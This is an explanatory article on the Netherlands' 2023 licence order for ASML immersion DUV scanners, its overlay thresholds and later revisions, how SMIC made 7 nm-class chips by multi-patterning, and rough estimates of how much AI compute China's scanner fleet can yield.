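# Liesje Schreinemacher's 2023 export controls and China's access to AI compute

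## What the 2023 Dutch order controls and what it leaves out

On 30 June 2023 the Dutch government published an order requiring a licence to export certain chipmaking machines. The machines, made by the Dutch company ASML, use deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The order joined a set of American controls that aim to keep China from making advanced chips, including those used to train and run AI models. Analysts still disagree about how far it limited China's AI compute, the total processing power available for that work. In 2026 the debate moved to the MATCH Act, a US bill that would ban sales of a much wider range of DUV machines to China. Two numbers in an annex determine which machines the Dutch order covers.

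Liesje Schreinemacher signed the order as Minister for Foreign Trade and Development Cooperation. A lawyer from the liberal party VVD, she held the post from January 2022 to July 2024. The Government of the Netherlands announced in *Liesje Schreinemacher hands over to Geoffrey van Leeuwen* (2023) that Van Leeuwen would stand in for her during her maternity leave, which began on 4 December 2023. She returned in April 2024.

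### Why AI chips depend on lithography

A chip is a stack of patterned layers built on a silicon disc called a wafer. For each layer, the factory coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film and loads it into a lithography machine, or scanner, which shines light through a mask that carries the pattern. A lens shrinks the image and projects it onto one small field of the wafer, and the scanner then moves on to the next field. ASML's product page for one such scanner, the *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di*, lists a fourfold reduction and a field of 26 by 33 millimetres. The factory then develops the film, etches away or adds material where the pattern allows, and repeats the process for the next layer.

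A single piece of silicon in an AI chip can be no larger than the area a lithography machine exposes at once, unless the factory stitches exposures together. The number of arithmetic units that fit on it therefore depends on how small the factory can make the transistors, as does the energy each calculation uses. A factory with coarser tools can still make AI chips, but each chip has less computing power and customers pay more for electricity.

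ASML sells several grades of scanner. The simpler deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines have only air between the lens and the wafer. Immersion DUV machines have a layer of water there, which sharpens the image, and use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm, millionths of a millimetre). Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light and can print in one exposure patterns that need several on an immersion machine.

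China was already cut off from EUV when the United States issued its controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment on 7 October 2022. The Dutch government had denied ASML permission to ship its most advanced equipment there since 2019, according to *Netherlands won't summarily agree to US export restrictions on China*, a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post. The remaining negotiations were over immersion DUV. Schreinemacher called the American worries justified but would not simply adopt the American rules.

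### The letter of March 2023

Schreinemacher announced Dutch rules on 8 March 2023 in a letter to the lower house of parliament, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking* (2023). The letter gave three aims for export control of chip technology: to keep Dutch goods out of undesirable end uses such as military deployment or weapons of mass destruction, to avoid undesirable long-term strategic dependencies, and to preserve Dutch technological leadership. The cabinet had adopted this framework on 18 December 2020, almost two years before the American controls, as she explained in an earlier letter, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking* (2022).

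Schreinemacher called the choice of machines "surgical". She wanted to avoid needless disruption of supply chains and to take account of international competition. Officials would judge each licence application separately, looking at the product, its possible uses, the end user and the country of destination.

The March letter does not contain the word "China". When the MP Derk Jan Eppink asked why, Schreinemacher replied on 11 April that Dutch export control is country-neutral (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Eppink*, 2023). Eppink also asked whether a clear dividing line would leave fewer grey areas than case-by-case decisions. She answered that the risk of undesirable end use differs between transactions with the same country. Her answer makes sense if the concern is military customers, since one Chinese factory may supply the army and another may not. It fits a concern about AI less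 well, because the total number of advanced chips a country can make matters more there than who owns each scanner.

Eppink also raised diversion through third countries. Schreinemacher thought the machines' size and complexity made them hard to reinstall elsewhere. She pointed out that staff from the Netherlands always help tune and maintain them, which also requires export licences.

Schreinemacher would have preferred an international control. The usual forum is the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that agree on lists of arms and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The European Union automatically adds whatever the group adopts to its own list. But the group works by consensus, and Schreinemacher told parliament that Russia, a member, could block the proposal. She submitted it anyway and in parallel used a provision of EU law that lets a member state control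 further goods on grounds of public security. Other member states could copy the Dutch list, but she doubted that many would do so at once, because few of them make such equipment.

China's ambassador warned the Dutch cabinet in the newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad*. In a later letter, *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking* (2023), dated 21 April, Schreinemacher said that the ambassador's words were his own, that trade between the two countries had reached €73 billion in 2021, and that the Netherlands was discussing the measures with China.

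### A military argument

Schreinemacher justified the order on military grounds. In the explanatory note to the order, published in the government gazette as the Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), she wrote that advanced chips can make a crucial contribution to certain military applications and can be used to develop high-grade weapons systems and weapons of mass destruction. The state therefore needs to check the end user and the end use before a machine leaves the country.

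AI does not appear there or in the March letter. Schreinemacher mentioned it once, in parentheses, in her December 2022 letter, as an example of a use for the chip technology covered by the new American rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, was far more explicit. It listed AI among its reasons in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), and argued that AI built on advanced chips improves the speed and accuracy of military decision-making, planning and logistics.

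Judging the Dutch order by its effect on China's AI compute therefore means holding it to an aim that Washington stated but The Hague did not. The Hague's full aims are somewhat uncertain, though, because the explanatory note also refers to "other, significant" long-term consequences for the security of the Netherlands and its allies, without naming them, and the December letter came with a confidential annex for MPs only.

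It is also unclear how well the order has achieved its stated aim. In 2025 the Dutch television programme Nieuwsuur told ASML that, according to the programme's own research, five of ASML's shipments in 2024 had gone to Chinese customers with ties to the defence industry. If that is right, it counts against the licensing system only where the goods needed a licence.

### The two thresholds

The order took effect on 1 September 2023. Exporters now need a licence from the minister to send the listed equipment from the Netherlands to a destination outside the EU. The list includes some machines that deposit thin films on wafers, so the order also affects a second Dutch company, ASM, as Bits&Chips reported in *Dutch export limits announced, ASM affected as well*. The list also includes pellicles, the membranes that protect EUV masks, and the software, technology and specially designed parts that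 go with the listed equipment.

Under the annex, a scanner that uses light of 193 nm or longer needs a licence only if it can print features of 45 nm or less and has a "dedicated chuck overlay" of 1.50 nm or less.

The annex defines the smallest feature by a formula:

smallest feature = 0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture expresses how wide a cone of light the lens can bring to a point. For an immersion scanner with 193 nm light and an aperture of 1.35, the sum is 48.25 ÷ 1.35, or about 36 nm. A dry scanner with an aperture of 0.93 comes out at about 52 nm and needs no licence. No dry scanner at this wavelength could get below 48 nm, in fact, because an aperture in air cannot exceed 1. The 45 nm condition is a roundabout way of writing "immersion". (Neither figure has anything to do with the "7 nm" in the trade name of a chip process, which does not measure any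 part of the chip.)

The order's overlay condition distinguishes more finely between scanners. Overlay is the accuracy with which a scanner aligns a new pattern with one already on the wafer, and the condition covers only patterns printed by the same machine. Overlay matters because immersion scanners lack the resolution to print the densest layers of an advanced chip in one exposure. The factory has to split each of these layers into several exposures, a method called multi-patterning, and align the lines of each exposure precisely between those of the last.

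The order's threshold applies to the machine, but factories can improve overlay in other ways. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, describes how they do so with extra measurement and with rework, in which they print a badly aligned layer again with corrections. They use both sparingly because they are expensive. A factory that reworked 30% of its wafers, for example, would need 30% more scanners.

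On the day the order appeared, ASML confirmed in its *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement* (2023) that it would need licences for the NXT:2000i and later immersion models but for no other DUV machine, so the older NXT:1980Di stayed outside the controls. ASML's product page gives the NXT:1980Di an overlay of 1.6 nm or less, which is 0.1 nm above the Dutch threshold. But when ASML (2015) announced the model's first shipment, it advertised a dedicated chuck overlay of 1.2 nm, which would fall well within the threshold. Both figures may be correct, because the order refers to a machine's maximum value, and 1.6 nm may be a ceiling that ASML guarantees while 1.2 nm was a result it had demonstrated. ASML does not explain the difference in either source.

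The scanner just outside the order's limit is capable, whichever figure is used. On its product page, ASML markets it for volume production "at advanced nodes", meaning recent generations of chip processes, and recommends it for multi-patterning. ASML told investors in its March 2023 *Statement regarding additional export controls* that less advanced immersion machines serve customers who mainly make older kinds of chip well. That is no doubt true, but the order did not stop other customers from buying the same machines.

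### How much the order changed at first

The order's explanatory note lends some support to the view that the order was symbolic. The ministry expected 24 licence applications at the start and 20 a year after that, and noted that the requirement affected only a small part of the companies' product range. In March and again in June, ASML forecast no material effect on its revenue.

Neither fact proves much about China. The 24 and the 20 cover every item on the list and every destination outside the EU, and a single licence can cover several exports, so they are not a count of scanners. ASML explained that its long-term scenarios rested mainly on worldwide demand, not on detailed assumptions about location. If a Korean factory takes a Chinese factory's place in the queue, China ends up with less capacity while ASML's revenue stays the same.

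The order's slow start is better evidence. *Bits&Chips* had written in the summer that everyone expected the ministry to refuse licences for Chinese customers, but ASML held a licence to ship two of the newly controlled models, the NXT:2050i and the NXT:2100i, during 2023. The company did not announce until 1 January 2024, in its *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024), that the Dutch government had recently withdrawn part of that licence, affecting a small number of customers in China. According to DutchNews' *ASML says Dutch government partly withdrew export licence* (2024), the machines cost €80 million to €90 million each, and Bloomberg attributed the decision to American pressure.

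DutchNews also cited the broadcaster NOS as saying that a formal ban on exporting these systems to China had taken effect on 1 January. The order contains no ban and no such date, so presumably the ministry's willingness to grant licences changed at New Year. Van Leeuwen, standing in for Schreinemacher, would not discuss individual licences or say whether Washington had asked for the withdrawal. But he told parliament that the ministry had by then granted a few licences for exports to China, as the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Zeedijk* (2024) records. The order therefore still allowed some of the most precise DUV scanners to reach China under licence during its first four months.

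### Washington reaches for the NXT:1980Di

The United States acted before the Dutch revised their threshold. On 17 October 2023, seven weeks after Huawei began selling its Mate 60 Pro phone with a Chinese-made 7 nm chip, the Bureau of Industry and Security released a rule covering scanners with an overlay above 1.50 nm and up to 2.4 nm. According to ASML's product page, the NXT:1980Di falls in that range.

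The Bureau extended the reach of American law to cover scanners in this band. Normally the US can control a foreign-made machine only if American parts make up more than a certain share of its value. For these scanners the Bureau cut the share to zero, so a single American component was enough, provided the machine was going to make advanced chips. Factories making older kinds of chip could still buy them. The zero share would not apply if the exporting country had the same machine on its own control list. In its *Statement regarding US government's export control regulations announcement* (2023), ASML said it understood that the new rule would affect a limited number of Chinese factories. It expected the regional split of its sales to shift somewhat, but no material effect on its outlook for 2023 or its long-term scenarios.

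Dutch MPs were angry all the same. During question time in the Tweede Kamer on 24 October, the Christian Democrat Mustafa Amhaouch complained that one American screw in a Dutch product was now enough for Washington to stop its export. Alexander Hammelburg of the liberal party D66 asked for countermeasures, but Schreinemacher declined. She said the Americans had made a different security analysis and were free to act on it, just as the Netherlands had done in June. She added that the American rule concerned a few models and a few destinations, but admitted that Washington had informed her only in outline.

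Schreinemacher agreed that Europe should handle such matters together. Reuters quoted her in *Dutch lawmakers question new US export restrictions on ASML chip machine* (2023), which misprints the model as "NXT1930Di". Her emphasis had changed since the earlier talks with Washington, when she told MPs that putting the question in an "EU basket" might end with the Netherlands giving away its DUV machines, as the South China Morning Post reported.

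The Dutch extension came almost a year later, under her successor, Reinette Klever. The Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024) added scanners with an overlay above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm to the list from 7 September 2024, again on military grounds. The ministry expected nine more applications at first and five a year after that.

The main effect of the 2024 update was to trigger an exception in the American rules, so ASML now had to apply to The Hague instead of Washington for licences to export its NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i models. In its *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024), ASML called this a technical change with no financial impact. The Dutch requirement is wider on paper, since it applies to any factory outside the EU and not only to those that make advanced chips, but its practical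 effect depends on which licences the ministry grants.

Klever widened the list again from 1 April 2025. The Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025) added inspection equipment, more deposition equipment, and upgrades that raise a controlled scanner's output by at least 1%. In November 2025 a European Commission regulation made the original 1.50 nm control EU law, and the Dutch government carried that regulation over in the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025). The control on the band from 1.50 to 2.40 nm, which includes the NXT:1980Di, remained purely Dutch.

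No version of the order covers the scanners that Chinese factories had already installed. ASML needed no Dutch licence to export any immersion machine before 1 September 2023, and it needed none for the NXT:1980Di for another year. The government can now influence those machines only indirectly, by controlling the specially designed parts, software and technical help that their owners still want from the Netherlands.

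## How SMIC made 7 nm chips without EUV, and what the Huawei Mate 60 Pro showed

The immersion scanners already in China were good enough to make 7 nm chips. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker, was selling them at least a year before the Dutch order took effect. It had no EUV machines, so it relied on multi-patterning.

### How multi-patterning works

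*Tech War or Phony War?* (Fuller, 2023) puts the finest line an immersion scanner can print at about 38 nm, close to the 36 nm that the Dutch formula gives. Each line needs a gap of about the same width beside it, so the pattern repeats about every 76 nm, a distance engineers call the pitch.

The densest wiring in a 7 nm chip needs a pitch of about 40 nm. Ahmad and Wagner (2026) cut open a chip made with N6, an improved 7 nm process from the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest contract chipmaker, and found roughly that pitch (*Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*). The smallest pitch that a single immersion exposure can print is about twice as large.

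The most direct solution is to split the pattern between two masks. The factory prints every second line, at a pitch of 80 nm, and etches those lines into a hard layer on the wafer. Then it coats the wafer with light-sensitive film again, shifts the pattern by 40 nm and prints the lines in between. The second set of lines is centred between the first only if the scanner aligns the two exposures accurately.

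Another method, self-aligned double patterning, removes that risk for the lines themselves. The factory prints temporary ridges at a pitch of 80 nm and covers them with a thin, even film. It etches the film off the horizontal surfaces, leaving it only on the sides of the ridges, and then removes the ridges. This leaves two thin walls for each ridge, at half the original pitch, and the thickness of the film determines their position. If the factory repeats the process with the walls as the new ridges, it halves the pitch again. Ahmad and Wagner concluded that SMIC uses this quadruple patterning in its newest process to turn a printed pitch of 128 nm into one of 32 nm.

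Self-aligned patterning still requires a precise scanner. The walls come out as long unbroken lines, so the factory needs more exposures to cut them into separate wires and to place the vertical connections between layers. Each cut has to hit one wire and miss the next, 40 nm away.

### What a misaligned layer costs

If a layer with lines and gaps of 20 nm each is printed in two exposures and the second lands 3 nm off, the gap on one side of each line shrinks to 17 nm and the gap on the other side grows to 23 nm. With an error of 1 nm, the gaps are 19 and 21 nm. Raaijmakers (2021) reported about this much improvement in ASML's immersion scanners between 2010 and 2021. The Dutch threshold of 1.50 nm falls between these two errors. Bart Paarhuis of ASML told Raaijmakers's audience that a small error makes features in neighbouring layers touch over a smaller area, which raises electrical resistance,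 so the chip is slower and uses more energy. A large error connects the wrong wires and makes the chip unusable.

The losses multiply with the number of steps. If each extra exposure ruined 1% of the chips on a wafer, 20 extra exposures would leave 82% of them working. If each ruined 3%, only 54% would be left. (Both rates are invented for the illustration.) The share of working chips is the yield, and it determines what each one costs:

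cost per working chip = cost of the wafer ÷ (chips on the wafer × yield)

Gregory Allen, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, gave realistic figures in *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*. He assumed 550 phone chips per wafer and a wafer price of $10,000, which is what Apple paid TSMC at 7 nm. His industry sources put SMIC's yield at roughly 50% in 2023, compared with 76% in TSMC's early 7 nm production in 2017. The Strategist's *Huawei's new Mate 60 phones are a lesson in unintended consequences* (2023) estimated that the extra steps needed to make 5 nm chips with DUV could raise lithography costs by around 60%. Lithography is about a third of a wafer's total cost, so the wafer would cost about 20% more.

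| Wafer cost | Yield | Working chips | Cost per working chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 76% | 418 | $24 |
| $10,000 | 50% | 275 | $36 |
| $12,000 | 50% | 275 | $44 |

The $12,000 wafer represents a process finer than TSMC's first 7 nm process, which also relied on DUV. In this example, the lower yield adds more to the cost than the extra steps do. The yield would be even lower for larger chips. If defects occur at random and half of all phone chips have none, only a quarter of chips twice that size will have none. AI chips are much larger than phone chips, although designers can make some defective chips usable by switching off the faulty parts.

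### From bitcoin miners to a phone

TSMC proved that 7 nm chips could be made commercially without EUV when it began shipping them in 2018 using only immersion DUV. It introduced a version made with EUV a year later. Van Gerven (2023) points out in *US’ China policy is at a crossroads* that TSMC ramped up production on ASML's NXT:1980i, the model that remained just outside the Dutch order in 2023.

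Huawei was one of TSMC's first 7 nm customers until American rules cut it off in 2020, after which it needed a Chinese manufacturer. In July 2022 the Canadian firm TechInsights, which takes chips apart to see how they were made, found that SMIC had been producing 7 nm chips for bitcoin mining, possibly since 2021. Mining chips are easier to make than phone processors because they need little dense memory. SMIC called this first process N+1 and had been working on a successor, N+2, since at least early 2020, according to Allen.

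Huawei put the Mate 60 Pro on sale on 29 August 2023, while the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, was visiting China. TechInsights took the phone apart with Bloomberg News and identified its processor, the Kirin 9000S, as a 7 nm chip that SMIC made on its N+2 process. The US export controls of October 2022 were meant to keep Chinese chipmakers from advancing beyond 14 nm.

The Dutch order took effect three days after the phone's launch, and the chips inside had left the factory before any Dutch licence requirement for DUV existed, so the phone is not evidence that the order failed. It shows how far SMIC could get with machines it had already bought. Both Fuller and Hogan (2023), in *Export Controls Are Only a Short-Term Solution to China's Chip Progress*, give January 2024 as the start of the Dutch controls. Allen's account explains the later date, since the licence requirement began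 in September but the Dutch let companies complete deliveries under existing licences until 1 January.

### The argument over the phone

Van Gerven thought that anyone surprised by a Chinese 7 nm chip "should have known better". The chronology supports him, since TSMC had made 7 nm chips without EUV five years earlier, when SMIC still had unrestricted access to Western chipmaking equipment. He also called the restrictions half-baked, because he thought they were far too weak to keep China at 14 nm and had no other clear purpose.

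Fuller, who studies Chinese technology policy at Copenhagen Business School, blamed Washington, calling the phone chip "a direct result of loose licensing". A source close to American toolmakers told him that officials had approved licences widely, with little regard for their own technical standards. SMIC also ordered equipment for its older factories that only its advanced Shanghai factory could plausibly use. Harjani (2023), in *China's Chip Industry*, reports that the US approved 188 licences for suppliers to SMIC, worth $42 billion, between November 2020 and April 2021.

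Loose licensing explains how SMIC got American tools for etching, depositing and inspecting layers, but it explains less about how SMIC got its scanners, which came from the Netherlands. As Fuller himself notes, the American rules of October 2022 missed the scanners because of an arithmetic slip. The rules set the limit at 45 nm, as the Dutch later did, but used a factor of 0.35 in the resolution formula where the Dutch used 0.25. With the American factor, an immersion scanner's resolution comes out at 50 nm, above the 45 nm limit, so the rules didn't cover it.

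Timing also weakens Fuller's case, at least for the period after October 2022. Allen reports that a factory can sometimes reuse more than 90% of its 14 nm equipment at finer processes. SMIC had offered 14 nm chips since 2019, so it already owned nearly all the equipment it needed for 7 nm. Stricter licensing after 2022 could have limited how many 7 nm chips SMIC made, but it would have come too late to prevent the first ones.

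Fuller expected the Dutch, Japanese and revised American rules to have their effect later. He thought that if officials enforced them strictly and SMIC's machines weren't properly serviced, China's most advanced process would eventually go back from 7 nm to 14 nm.

Hogan, writing in *War on the Rocks*, argued that it was never realistic to expect SMIC to go backwards, and that export controls should be judged by how far they impede progress. That standard is sensible, but it requires an estimate of what SMIC would have achieved without the controls. Hogan relied instead on signs of low output. Some analysts put SMIC's yield below 50% and others above it, against an industry norm of 90% or more. She also took the Mate 60 Pro selling out almost at once as a sign of limited stock, though strong demand could also explain it.

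Other analysts were more pessimistic about SMIC. Matthew Schleich and William Reinsch wrote in CSIS's *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China’s Domestically Produced High-End Chip* that the yield could be as low as 15% and that 7 nm production would probably be unprofitable and unsustainable. Raimondo said there was "no evidence" that China could make the chips at scale.

Allen's figures allow a rough check of SMIC's yield. One of his industry sources put SMIC's capacity for 14 nm and 7 nm chips at 35,000 wafers a month, about a third of it for 7 nm. With 550 chips on a wafer, that third would produce about 38 million phone chips a year at a 50% yield, but fewer than 12 million at 15%. Huawei expected to sell roughly 20 million phones with the new chip in 2023, and industry analysts reported a target of 60 million for 2024. Those plans make little sense at a 15% yield,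 unless Huawei was also using old stocks of TSMC chips, as some analysts suspected.

Allen thought China had made a real advance and that the controls should be tighter. In his view, the gap between China's best chips and the world's best had narrowed despite the controls, and the Dutch and Japanese rules had come too late to stop SMIC from building a large 7 nm factory. He doubted that piecemeal measures could now shut the factory down. He saw a clear way to do so only if the United States, the Netherlands and Japan restricted exports to all of China at the same time and without warning, especially exports of raw materials.

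*The Strategist*, published by an Australian think tank, concluded that sanctions had "fuelled innovation", though it also wanted tighter ones. The Mate 60 Pro is weak evidence for this, because SMIC started on N+2 before the main controls existed, and heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* reports that the process is said to be a close copy of TSMC's. In a later essay for the Lowy Institute, Harjani also raised the possibility that sanctions had spurred innovation, but noted that Chinese chipmakers still depended entirely on foreign technology for these chips. He added that a government may accept expensive chips when the political stakes are high, which the pessimists about cost had neglected.

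### SMIC's processes since 2023

SMIC kept making 7 nm-class chips rather than falling back to 14 nm. In late 2025 Huawei released a phone processor, the Kirin 9030, which SMIC made on a third 7 nm-class process. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified the process as N+3 and found it "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

In a more detailed teardown, Ahmad and Wagner of the research firm SemiAnalysis measured 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than the 107.7 million of TSMC's N6. To reach that density, SMIC had to use quadruple patterning on its finest wiring layer, whereas N6 needs only double patterning. Quadruple patterning requires more masks, leaves less room for alignment error and costs more. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that a further step, N+4, could match the density of TSMC's 5 nm process, but only if SMIC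 uses quadruple patterning on more layers. They expect this step to take longer than the last one.

How far SMIC trails TSMC depends on the measure. In performance, Ahmad and Wagner put the Kirin 9030 Pro level with Android flagship phones about three years old. The gap in process technology is wider. Huawei was selling a TSMC-made 5 nm chip in 2020, according to Tom's Hardware, and six years later SMIC has not matched that process. The gap is widest in energy use. One of Apple's low-power processor cores does 20% more work than Huawei's fastest core while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5, though part of that difference is due to Huawei's designs rather than SMIC's manufacturing.

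In September 2026 Huawei launched the Kirin 9050 Pro, which stacks two pieces of silicon. According to an analysis of chip photographs cited in IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), SMIC made the computing layer on N+3 and the memory layer on N+2. The article also quotes the research firm Bernstein as saying that the gap to Apple has narrowed from about four years to three. Huawei claims a 55% increase in transistor density, but it counts the transistors in both layers against the area of one. The two pieces have a combined area of about 241 square millimetres, compared with about 140 for the Kirin 9030. Huawei has gained speed and efficiency by using more silicon per phone, on processes SMIC already had.

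SMIC does not publish its yields. Sohail's *SMIC’s Current 5nm Yields Rumored To Be In The 60-70 Percent Range* repeated a tipster's disputed figure for a "5 nm" process that later teardowns did not find. If that figure refers to N+3, it would still be below the yield TSMC achieved at 7 nm in 2017. After SMIC reported its results for the last quarter of 2025, investment analysts at Dolphin Research wrote that low yield on its 7 nm-class chips was still holding down its margins. SMIC's average cost per wafer rose by $56 that quarter, while its average price rose by only $37.

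The forecast that 7 nm production would prove unsustainable was wrong, as SMIC has kept making such chips for more than three years. Global Times' *Chinese chip giant SMIC's Q2 net profit jumps nearly 262%* (2026) reports that the company earned a net profit of $479 million on record revenue of $3 billion in the second quarter of 2026. These figures also cover SMIC's large business in older chips, so they don't show whether the advanced ones make money.

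Van Gerven's forecast has been the most accurate so far. He expected SMIC to make roughly a 5 nm chip with its existing tools and then get stuck until China could build better tools, and SMIC is now approaching that point. The controls also look effective by Hogan's standard, since TSMC went from 7 nm to 5 nm in about two years, while SMIC has spent about five on versions of 7 nm. But most of that delay is probably due to the lack of EUV, which China could not buy even before 2023. TSMC used EUV for its 5 nm process, and no major chipmaker outside China has mass-produced 5 nm chips without it.

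The 2023 order can account for much less. It cannot explain poor yields at plain 7 nm, since TSMC reached a 76% yield with a scanner the order did not control. It matters more for N+3 and its successors, where quadruple patterning leaves less room for error and more precise scanners help more. SMIC could buy those scanners without a Dutch licence until September 2023, so the order mainly limits how many more it can add.

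## How much AI compute the machines in China can produce

Governments that restrict chipmaking machines to slow another country's AI rely on an argument, called compute governance, that whoever controls chips and computing power can influence who develops AI, and how. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues make this argument in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argue that large AI projects are detectable because they need thousands of specialised chips in data centres that draw a lot of power. Chips are physical goods, so a government can keep particular users from getting them, which is much harder with data, algorithms or trained models. Computing power is also easy to measure, and a small number of companies dominate the key steps in making chips.

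Lithography machines share most of these properties. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* puts ASML's share of the immersion market at 98.7%, so one government can cut off nearly the whole supply. However, computing power is harder to estimate from a count of these machines than from a count of AI chips, which converts directly. The same machine can print AI processors, phone chips, memory or car chips, and outsiders can't tell from the count how factories divide their time.

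Controls on machines also work more slowly than controls on chips. Blocking a shipment of finished chips reduces the buyer's compute immediately, while blocking a scanner reduces the number of chips a factory can make over the following years, and the scanners it already owns keep running. Production time adds to the delay. SMIC takes about eight months to turn a wafer into a packaged Ascend, Huawei's AI chip, compared with about three months for TSMC on similar processes, according to JP Morgan estimates cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

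Controls on chipmaking machines limit only the chips a country makes for itself. Chinese companies can still import chips, smuggle them or rent them in foreign data centres, possibly in large quantities. The Council on Foreign Relations lists a Reuters report of 19 November 2026 in which a House committee says that the US approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months. Approved sales do not always lead to deliveries, but the number is of the same order of magnitude as Huawei's yearly output.

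### How many scanners China has

*Lithography War* (2026), by @lithos_graphein, a pseudonymous engineer with 30 years in lithography, estimates that 350 immersion scanners, together worth more than $25 billion, are operating in China. The AI Futures Project counts about 180 DUV machines imported between 2021 and 2024. That count must include only immersion machines, because ASML sells far more DUV machines of all kinds. Its head of China told TMTPost (*ASML Has Installed 1,400 Lithography and Metrology Machines in China*, 2023) that the company was aiming for a capacity of 500 to 600 a year. If both figures for immersion machines are right, about half of China's fleet arrived in those four years.

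China's purchases rose as the controls approached. The Netherlands, the United States and Japan reached an agreement in January 2023, but deliveries under existing licences continued until the end of the year. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, used ASML's data to calculate that China took 26% of the immersion machines the company sold in 2022, 45% in 2023 and 70% in 2024. These shares don't show how many machines arrived between the January agreement and the end of 2023.

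Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) write in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, that Chinese companies generally use the gap between the announcement of a control and its start to order years' worth of equipment. ASML gave a more ordinary explanation for 2023 in its annual report, quoted on the TechPowerUp forum by T0@st. It said that Chinese customers had received significantly fewer systems than they ordered in the previous two years, and that changes in other customers' timing freed machines for them. The two explanations could both be true of 2023, but the backlog is a less convincing explanation for 2024, when China's share rose again.

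Most of these purchases fell outside the 2023 order. TMTPost reported that the products ASML could no longer ship to China in 2024 made up about 10–15% of its 2023 sales there, an estimate made after both the Dutch order and the American rule of October 2023. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that Chinese orders for the NXT:1980i, the model just outside the Dutch overlay limit, nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, while orders for the more precise NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i fell to zero. Some of these more precise machines had already arrived. The Dutch trade magazine Computable reported that large Chinese chipmakers received theirs in the autumn of 2023, before the ministry withdrew permission for the few still waiting.

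ASML may have shipped more DUV machines in 2023 than the Dutch government expected. Baazil and Koc (2025), two journalists who covered ASML for Bloomberg, describe a broken "gentlemen's agreement" in *De belangrijkste machine ter wereld*. According to the retelling in 3DTested's *ASML allegedly offered to spy on China for the US*, ASML was to deliver only a limited number of DUV machines that it was contractually bound to supply, but its chief executive, Peter Wennink, allegedly sold more. Prime Minister Mark Rutte reportedly warned him that the company was entering dangerous territory.

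In its *Statement relating to recent book publication* (2025), ASML rejects any claim that it "consciously and willingly" broke an agreement with a government. A commentator in Bits&Chips called the story "thinly sourced". Baazil and Koc had already written in their note on method that they spoke to more than a hundred people on condition of anonymity and never based an important revelation on one side alone. The dispute matters for diplomacy, but nobody can calculate an amount of compute from it without knowing the number of machines.

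Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told a House subcommittee on 20 November 2025 that China depends on ASML's immersion machines for all of its advanced AI chips and the memory that goes with them (Ball 2025, *Export Control Loopholes*). ASML's market share makes this close to certain for anything made inside China. Ball also said that Chinese companies buy the NXT:1980i for older kinds of chip and then stockpile it or divert it to advanced production lines.

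He gave no examples of this and no quantities. The tripling of orders is consistent with his account, but also with a real expansion in older chips, where the House committee found China's market share rising. Patel and colleagues write that certain SMIC sites could legally receive the NXT:1980, so some of the machines may not need to be diverted.

### From scanners to AI chips

The number of wafers a scanner can process depends on how many exposures each wafer needs. If a scanner makes 100,000 exposures a month and a 7 nm wafer needs 40 of them on an immersion machine (both round guesses), one scanner supports 2,500 wafers a month. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity for processes of 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and call this conservative. At that rate, 60,000 wafers a month would need 24 scanners. Even if the true number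 is three times as high, it is a small part of the fleet of 350, although most of those scanners are presumably used for older chips and memory.

The rest of the chain is a multiplication:

compute per year = wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip × performance per chip

A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer. For example, 1,000 wafers a month, with 80 candidate dies each and a yield of 40%, would produce 384,000 working dies a year.

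Those round numbers are close to the real ones for the Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that published a detailed study of Huawei's production in 2026, gives it two dies of about 665 square millimetres each. About 80 dies of that size fit on a standard 300 mm wafer. For the yield, Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that SMIC's 7 nm process has a defect density near 0.14, about double that of TSMC's N5 and N6. The unit is presumably defects per square centimetre. If defects fall at random, the share of dies without one is

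yield = e^(−defect density × die area)

which comes to 39% for a 910C die.

Huawei made the dies smaller in its next chip, the Ascend 950, which has two of about 400 square millimetres. Epoch AI thinks the likely reason was yield, because SMIC had to make more of them. The formula shows how much Huawei gains:

| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Dies per wafer | 80 | 143 |
| Yield at 0.14 defects per cm² | 39% | 57% |
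| Working dies per wafer | 32 | 82 |
| Chips per wafer, at two dies each | 16 | 41 |
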